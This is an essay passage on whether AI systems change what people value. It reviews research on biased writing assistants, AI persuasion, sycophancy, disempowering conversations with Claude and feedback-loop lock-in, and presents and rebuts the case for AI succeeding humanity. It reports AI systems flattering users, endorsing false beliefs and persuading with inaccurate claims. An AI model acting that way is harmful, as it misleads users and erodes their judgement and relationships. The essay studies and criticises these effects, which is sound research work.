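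Others go further and welcome AI successors, a view known as successionism. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it. On this view, wanting the future to belong to biological humans is a kind of prejudice, and more capable minds might do things we would admire if we could understand them.

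One reply is that capable minds needn't do anything admirable. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. AI systems learn about human values from human writing, but they could know what people value without sharing those values, as a swindler does. Human children's goals vary within narrower limits, because children need food and company as their parents do and spend years with people who correct them. AI systems may also feel nothing, in which case a future that contained only them might have nobody in it to benefit.

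Another reply is that people alive now can accept that their grandchildren will disagree with them and still object to being pushed aside in their own lifetimes. Handing the future to AI would also be hard to reverse, so it would do badly by Ammann's standard even if most people agreed to it at the time. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Kulveit suggested that the view spreads partly because it comforts people who are building something they fear. Even if that explains some of its appeal, the successionists could still be right.

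### Good reasons and flattery

The tests matter most in ordinary conversations with AI. Suppose a farmer who keeps hens in cages asks an AI system about new regulations. The system mentions evidence that hens will work hard to reach a nest before they lay. She disputes this, asks a vet and watches her own birds. After two months she decides she was wrong not to care about their frustration, and starts to replace the cages at considerable cost.

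A retired teacher talks to a chatbot every evening. It praises his judgement and agrees with him whenever he complains about his friends. He used to think that a good friend would contradict him. Two years later, he finds contradiction merely unpleasant and has stopped calling most of his friends.

| Test | The farmer | The teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Did the old value stay fixed? | No | No |
| Would the original self approve of the result? | Probably not | No |
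| Does the later self approve? | Yes | Yes |
| Would the person endorse it on informed reflection? | Probably | Probably not |
| Did the person direct the change? | Yes | Hardly, though he could have logged off |

Only informed reflection and the process distinguish the farmer's case from the teacher's. The farmer's change depended on reasons she could check, and she would have kept her cages if the vet had convinced her that the evidence was wrong. The teacher had nothing to check, and the chatbot would have praised the opposite opinions just as warmly. It also gradually replaced the people who might have pointed this out to him.

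We could test both changes by telling the farmer and the teacher how they came about. The farmer might learn that a company selling cage-free barns had trained the system to leave out evidence in favour of cages, such as lower rates of some injuries. Every reason it gave her could still be true. If she looked at the missing evidence and kept her new view, the change would be hers. If the teacher learned how his chatbot worked and was appalled, that would be good evidence that he had lost something. But by then he might not mind hearing only agreement, so it would be better to tell him in the first month, while he still cared.

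Even a change that is not a loss for the farmer may be a loss for a whole country. If copies of the same system persuaded 10,000 farmers, few might still disagree strongly enough to look for evidence the system had omitted.

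## Does working with AI change what people value?

The farmer and the teacher are invented, but researchers have tested whether AI changes real people in similar ways. Their results are easy to overstate because studies often don't separate opinions, tastes, moral judgements and lasting values. A nurse's view that her hospital should stop charging visitors for parking is an opinion, and her liking for short emails is a taste. Her belief that a colleague was wrong to hide a mistake from a patient is a moral judgement. That judgement comes from a lasting value, honesty, which she has cared about since childhood and which guides her outside work too.

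An opinion can change while the values behind it stay the same. If a chatbot told the nurse that parking charges paid for the children's ward, she might come to support them because she still cares about sick children. Kanwal and Tran similarly distinguish layers of preference, from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity down to abstract values such as security or benevolence. The deeper layers usually change more slowly, so a change of opinion is weak evidence of a change in values.

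### Writing assistants with a built-in opinion

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that suggested text whenever they paused. Without telling them, the researchers had instructed the assistant to argue in favor of social media with one group and against it with the other.

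People whose AI writing assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue in its favour as those who wrote unaided. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those without an assistant. The effect sizes were small, at 0.22 for the assistant that favoured social media and 0.19 for the one that opposed it. With an effect of 0.22, a random person who had the favourable assistant would have a more favourable opinion than a random person who wrote unaided about 56% of the time.

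Few participants noticed the bias. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Some people probably accepted suggestions to finish faster, but the assistant also affected the writing of those who took four to six minutes. Their posts leaned its way from the first sentence, so it doesn't seem to have persuaded them one argument at a time. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer what they think from what they just wrote. Opinions formed this way might not last long, but the experiment took only minutes and was too short to show whether they do.

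The researchers chose social media because they expected few people to have entrenched views on it. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a larger follow-up on more contentious subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. It consisted of two experiments with over 2,500 people, run by a team that included Mor Naaman, who had also worked on the first study. Participants who wrote with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote without one. Views shifted even among people who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions, and a warning that AI can make mistakes didn't prevent the shift.

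A person's view of the death penalty is closer to her values than her view of social media. But one of the assistant's suggestions was that executions violate the US constitution, and a person could accept that without changing how much she cares about mercy or retribution. Both teams deliberately biased their assistants, so ordinary assistants may affect opinions less than these did.

### AI against expert persuaders

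Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI that openly argued for a position. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a person, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best of the human persuaders could win £1,000.

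| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching on the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The shifts are measured against people who chatted about a neutral subject. The AI's lead came mostly from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

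Persuaders who made more factual claims shifted opinions further, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell who had made things up. This suggests that the AI mainly changed what people believed about the policies and may have left their values unchanged. But an opinion that depends on false claims would fail the test of informed reflection, even if the person's values had not changed.

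The fourth experiment measured donations, which are better evidence of what people care about than ratings. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser. However, when participants were given another chance to donate about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect of either conversation.

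The changes in opinion also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants again after five to ten months, usually about ten. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero.

A residue of 1.9 points from one conversation is small, but many people talk to chatbots every day. The total effect of repeated conversations depends on how each effect fades between the two measurements, which nobody knows. Suppose a chatbot pushes someone one point towards an opinion every week, and 15% of each push is left after ten months. If each push fades at a steady rate, the total levels off at about 23 points. If each push fades to 15% within days and then stays there, the total keeps growing by nearly eight points a year. Both figures are probably too high, because a familiar argument persuades less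 each time, and friends and newspapers push in other directions.

People seem to resist persuasion by AI more on matters they settled long ago, though the evidence is mixed. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election moved likely Trump voters towards her by about four points out of 100. Similar chatbots moved opposing voters in Canada and Poland by about ten. The effect may have been smaller in the US because Americans had already heard a lot about both candidates. In the British experiments, by contrast, 48% of those who began by opposing a proposal supported it after talking to the AI. But the debaters had picked those proposals as the ones they could argue for best, so people may have been unusually easy to persuade on them.

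### What flattery does to a quarrel

The teacher's chatbot agreed with him and didn't argue for anything. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often AI models do this. They collected 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had found the writer at fault in every case, but 11 AI models cleared the writer in 51% of them on average.

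They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In the more realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot, which the researchers had told to treat some participants' behaviour as justified and others' as unjustified. On a seven-point scale, people with the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than people with the disapproving one, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other experiment, participants only imagined being in a quarrel and read one response, and the differences were about two points and one and a half points.

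Some of the gap in these numbers may come from criticism making people humbler rather than from flattery, because the comparison chatbot disapproved of what the participant had done. A third group, with a neutral chatbot or none at all, would have separated the two effects.

Participants also trusted the approving chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford University (2026) that users know models flatter them. Yet Cheng and colleagues found that people called the approving chatbot objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one. The version later published in *Science* covers three experiments and 2,405 people. According to The Decoder, using a neutral tone or labeling the response as AI-written made no difference.

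The study measured participants' moral judgements about their own conduct, and an intention, in a single session. A man who values fairness can wrongly conclude that he was fair to his sister and still value fairness as much as before. A single session can't show whether years of reassurance from a chatbot every evening would make him worse at noticing when he is unfair, or make him stop minding.

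AI can sway people's moral judgements. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked 767 Americans whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had given the researchers arguments on both sides, and participants' answers shifted towards whichever advice they read. Most said they would have answered the same way without the advice.

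### What happens in real conversations

Experimenters decide what their chatbots do, so their results can't show how often people encounter this kind of influence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated three kinds of potential harm in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

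| Potential harm | What counted as severe |
|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies invented information |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI |
| Distorted actions | The user leaves many decisions and actions to the AI |

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The other two kinds each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software development.

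The rates depend heavily on the grader. Claude's grades were within one level of a person's more than 95% of the time, but a grader that called moderate cases severe would also pass that check. If Claude wrongly graded one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. But the first filter missed just over a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would make the rates too low.

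Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on a conspiracy theory that the AI had endorsed. In 0.018%, the user had acted against their own values. Some people later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, and said things like "it wasn't me". Their regret suggests that their values had survived, because they could still tell that the messages didn't reflect those values.

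The search found no case in which the AI had visibly distorted someone's value judgements. I find this only slightly reassuring, because the researchers could mainly look for regret or resentment, and someone whose values had really changed would have nothing to regret.

Users didn't usually resist. In cases involving distorted beliefs, they most often sought confirmation and built on it. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average, so training on such ratings could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that scores answers for being helpful, honest and harmless, the kind developers use to train chatbots. It sometimes gave the higher score to the answer that left the user less in charge. Potentially harmful conversations became more common in the rated set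 between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the AI had changed or different people had started leaving ratings.

### When everyone uses the same models

A small influence on each person could matter more if millions of people received the same one. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that people and AI could lead each other into a shared and lasting error. In their mathematical model, a group of people is trying to estimate an unknown quantity:

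1. Each person gathers some evidence, forms an opinion and shares it with the AI.
2. The AI combines all the opinions and gives everyone the result.
3. Each person treats this as independent evidence, though it already contains her own opinion, and becomes more confident.
4. The AI learns from these more confident opinions, and the cycle repeats.

Let n be the number of people, a the weight the AI gives each person's opinion, and b the weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. The group becomes stuck on a wrong answer if:

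n × a × b > 1

Each round trip through the AI multiplies the weight of old opinions by n × a × b. With n = 100 people and weights a and b both at 0.09, the product is 0.81, so after ten round trips an old opinion has about an eighth of its original weight. New evidence then corrects early mistakes, and the group finds the right answer. If a and b are both 0.11, the product is 1.21, and an old opinion counts nearly seven times as much after ten round trips, so the group's initial errors outweigh everything it learns later.

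The condition may be harder to meet than it looks, even with millions of users, because people probably give less weight to a source as the crowd behind it grows. The AI may also have evidence that doesn't come from its users, and people can check facts elsewhere. More importantly for values, the model assumes that there is a right answer and that people receive noisy evidence about it. These assumptions fit questions about vaccines better than the question of whether loyalty matters more than honesty.

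Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with a small language model. A hundred copies played people with varied opinions on four topics and repeatedly consulted another copy, which played an authority and could see all their opinions. On every topic, the group's opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. But the simulated people all ran on the same model and had instructions to trust the authority, so they may have converged much more readily than real people would.

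For evidence about real people, the researchers used about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT's models over a year. They selected the concepts most concerned with morality, politics and religion, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and measured variety by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. Variety fell over the year among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. However, the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

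Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, and they aren't certain what caused the drops. The topics people raise with a chatbot are also a poor measure of what they value. Someone may stop asking about euthanasia because she got her answer, even if she still cares about the issue.

Researchers have observed part of the loop in the laboratory. In Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. When a biased AI system disagreed with them, they changed their answer about 33% of the time, and their own judgements became more biased. The experiment measured perception rather than values.

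There is stronger evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025), 118 people from India and the United States wrote about subjects such as food and festivals. With AI suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. The study covered only two countries, so it is weak evidence of how writing would change elsewhere.

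The kind of model seems to matter. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) found that essays became more similar when people wrote with a model trained on human feedback, but not with a base model. This gives some support to NicholasKees and janus, who wanted researchers to work with base models.

An Indian writer who accepts an AI's American-sounding description of Diwali may love the festival as much as ever. But her readers see only the description, and later models may train on it. Her children could then grow up with fewer descriptions of the festival as she knew it. A change in expression might therefore become a change in values a generation later, though nobody has shown that this happens.

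### Changes that people may welcome

AI can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 answered their reasons with specific evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

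This is closer to the farmer's change than to the teacher's, since participants received reasons they could check. Many of them would probably endorse the change even after learning how it happened. But Hackenburg and colleagues point to other research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. The same skill can move people toward such beliefs or away from them, depending on who trains and instructs the AI.

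Researchers could measure directly whether people endorse such changes. They usually tell participants at the end how the experiment was meant to influence them, as Cheng and colleagues did. If they then asked the same questions again, they would learn how many participants kept their new opinion after finding out where it came from.

### Directing agents, and years of use

The studies cover short periods, and none of them measured lasting values.

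| Study | What it measured | Longest period |
|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | An opinion | Minutes |
| Cheng and colleagues | A moral judgement and an intention | One session |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions and donations | Up to ten months |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs of distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions | One conversation |
| Qiu and colleagues | The variety of concepts in users' messages | A year |

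They didn't measure tastes either, so they could not have detected a change like that of the patient whose brain stimulator made him like Johnny Cash. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a study closer to ordinary life, in which 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks. But the study measured loneliness and dependence rather than values, and it was much shorter than the two years over which the teacher lost his friends.

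All these people talked or wrote with a model. Nobody seems to have tested whether directing agents changes what the director values, and the results for conversation may not apply. The housing officer hardly talks to her 1,000 agents, so they have few chances to flatter her or argue with her. But she learns about the flats mainly from their reports. If the agents report how many cases they closed, she might slowly come to care about that number, much as managers of human staff can become attached to their targets. The closest evidence is that experienced users give Claude Code more freedom than new users do. This is probably because they trust the tool more, and needn't involve their values.

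A proper test would take years. Researchers could assign some housing officers to direct AI agents and others to work as before, then give both groups the same task every year without any AI. For example, each officer might divide a repairs budget between the flats in the worst condition and the tenants who had waited longest. The researchers would need nearly 400 officers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size that Jakesch and colleagues found. For an effect of 0.1, they would need nearly 1,600 in each group, plus replacements for those who left.

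The agents would change several times before such a study ended, so its results would partly describe systems no one used any more. The comparison group would also be hard to keep. METR has already had trouble finding programmers who will do tasks without AI, and housing officers might be no more willing to work without it for five years.
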